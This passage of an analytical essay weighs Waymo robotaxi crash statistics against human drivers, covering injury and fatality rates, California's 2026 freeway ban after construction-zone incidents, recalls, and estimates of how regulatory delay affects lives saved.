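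The two sets of figures differ more in their crash rates than in their percentages. Waymo puts the human rate at 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.49. Waymo raises the human rate to allow for unreported injuries and for the busier streets its cars use, but also counts more of its own minor injuries. These differences nearly cancel out, but an analyst who adjusted only the human rate or only Waymo's rate could make Waymo look much better or much worse.

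Both comparisons rely on Waymo's own mileage reports, and neither shows how safe another company's cars would be. Results also vary by city. Teoh and colleagues found only a 35% reduction in crashes in San Francisco, and the crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than that of human drivers, though Waymo had driven few miles there. Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, too few to show whether they are safer or more dangerous than human drivers around bicycles.

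Part of Waymo's advantage comes from empty cars, which have nobody inside to injure. Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). If half the miles are empty, an 82% reduction per mile becomes 64% per mile with a passenger, compared with a private car that always carries someone. Human taxis also drive empty miles, so Waymo compares better with them. None of this comes close to erasing the difference. The evidence is very strong that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer injury crashes than human drivers on surface streets in these cities.

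The evidence on deaths is much weaker. The human drivers in the study by Teoh and colleagues were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's vehicles would have been involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes over their 50 million miles. They were involved in none, but a fleet with the same rate as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of the same result.

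Over 271 million miles, the expected number rises to about six. Waymo's published totals combine deaths with serious injuries, so the conclusion depends on how many of its three or so worst crashes were fatal. A one-sided 5% test would show that Waymo's rate is lower only if there was at most one death. The test is rough because the human rate is an average over several cities and may not match the streets that Waymo uses.

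It also matters which deaths count. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, police told CBS News (*Man dies after being hit by car*, 2026). Waymo's published comparison ignores fault, so a death like this would count against the robotaxi even if no driver could have avoided it. The human figures also include such deaths, but with so few fatal crashes, one like this can change the result.

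Waymo's software also changes constantly. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer of MIT warns that the technology may have changed since the cars drove many of those miles. Certifying the current version would require leaving out most of the record or assuming that updates never make the cars worse.

### Good averages and repeated faults

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from freeways. Sataua reports that three of them had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101 six days earlier, and another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. It stopped driverless freeway rides in every city but kept its surface-street service, which provides more than half a million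 rides a week.

The crash record doesn't contradict this decision, because its human benchmarks exclude freeways. A car can also be safer than human drivers on average and still make mistakes that few of them would make, such as driving into a site full of workers. If such mistakes are rare enough, they won't show up in the average until one kills someone.

Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. Similar incidents in May led to an earlier restriction, and the company stopped freeway rides until late July. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles because they might drive into construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Federal regulators are also asking whether a fix to keep the vehicles from passing stopped school buses worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents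 happened after the date by which Waymo said the corrected software was fully in place.

California will lift the ban when Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to such hazards. The company may still test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so it can gather evidence during the wait. The delay therefore has some option value, which a ban on all testing would not have.

### From delay to deaths

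Any estimate of the lives lost to a delay depends on an assumption about what would have happened without it. According to Goldin's *Autonomous Vehicles Would Have Saved Lives in California and New York*, a report from Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, estimated that automated cars could have prevented 1,300 deaths in California between 2020 and 2022. The report assumed full deployment throughout those years. But Waymo's driverless cars covered only about 70,000 miles in San Francisco in 2022, and permits could not have produced millions of finished cars. The figure therefore measures the benefit of having a mature technology two decades early, and regulators were not holding back most of that benefit.

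Human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles, so the service has probably prevented no more than about six so far. By the company's count, it has also prevented roughly 840 injury crashes. A year's delay at this scale would directly cause few deaths. If it pushes the whole later expansion back by a year, the eventual loss could be the 27,000 lives saved each year in RAND's mature scenario, but most of those deaths would occur decades from now. The loss could also be smaller, because developers might catch up in the meantime or buyers might switch faster to a safer car, as they do in RAND's late scenario.

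Actual events have followed neither of RAND's two scenarios. Waymo's cars were already far more than 10% safer than human drivers when they entered wide service, which began with a few thousand vehicles in a few cities. Teoh and colleagues note that earlier studies found crash rates 64% and 55% below the human rate, compared with 68% in theirs. This flat trend gives little support to the idea that safety improves rapidly once cars are on the road, though it may conceal real progress because the methods differ and the cars now drive in more places. Public driving did expose the problems with construction zones and school buses, which tests had missed or failed to fix. A few thousand closely watched cars were enough to expose these problems, so learning from deployment does not require selling the cars to everyone.

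Releasing automated vehicles early could lead to more deaths if it provokes a backlash that delays their wider use. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, and in 2023 a car from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Both programmes shut down. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Building Trust Through Transparency* (2026) cites a survey from early 2025 in which only 13% of US drivers said they would trust riding in a self-driving car.

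RAND's two totals imply that early introduction saves more lives on average unless the chance that a bad early crash ends the technology for good exceeds about 47%. This assumes that a late introduction carries no such risk. The failures so far ended individual programmes, and Waymo kept expanding after both, so a permanent end to the whole industry looks much less likely than 47%. A smaller setback could still cancel the advantage of releasing cars that are barely better than people, since that advantage is tiny at first. In passages quoted by Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017), Kalra and Groves wrote that requiring only a 10% improvement may be too permissive given what people expect of machines, and that "a middle ground" may save the most lives.
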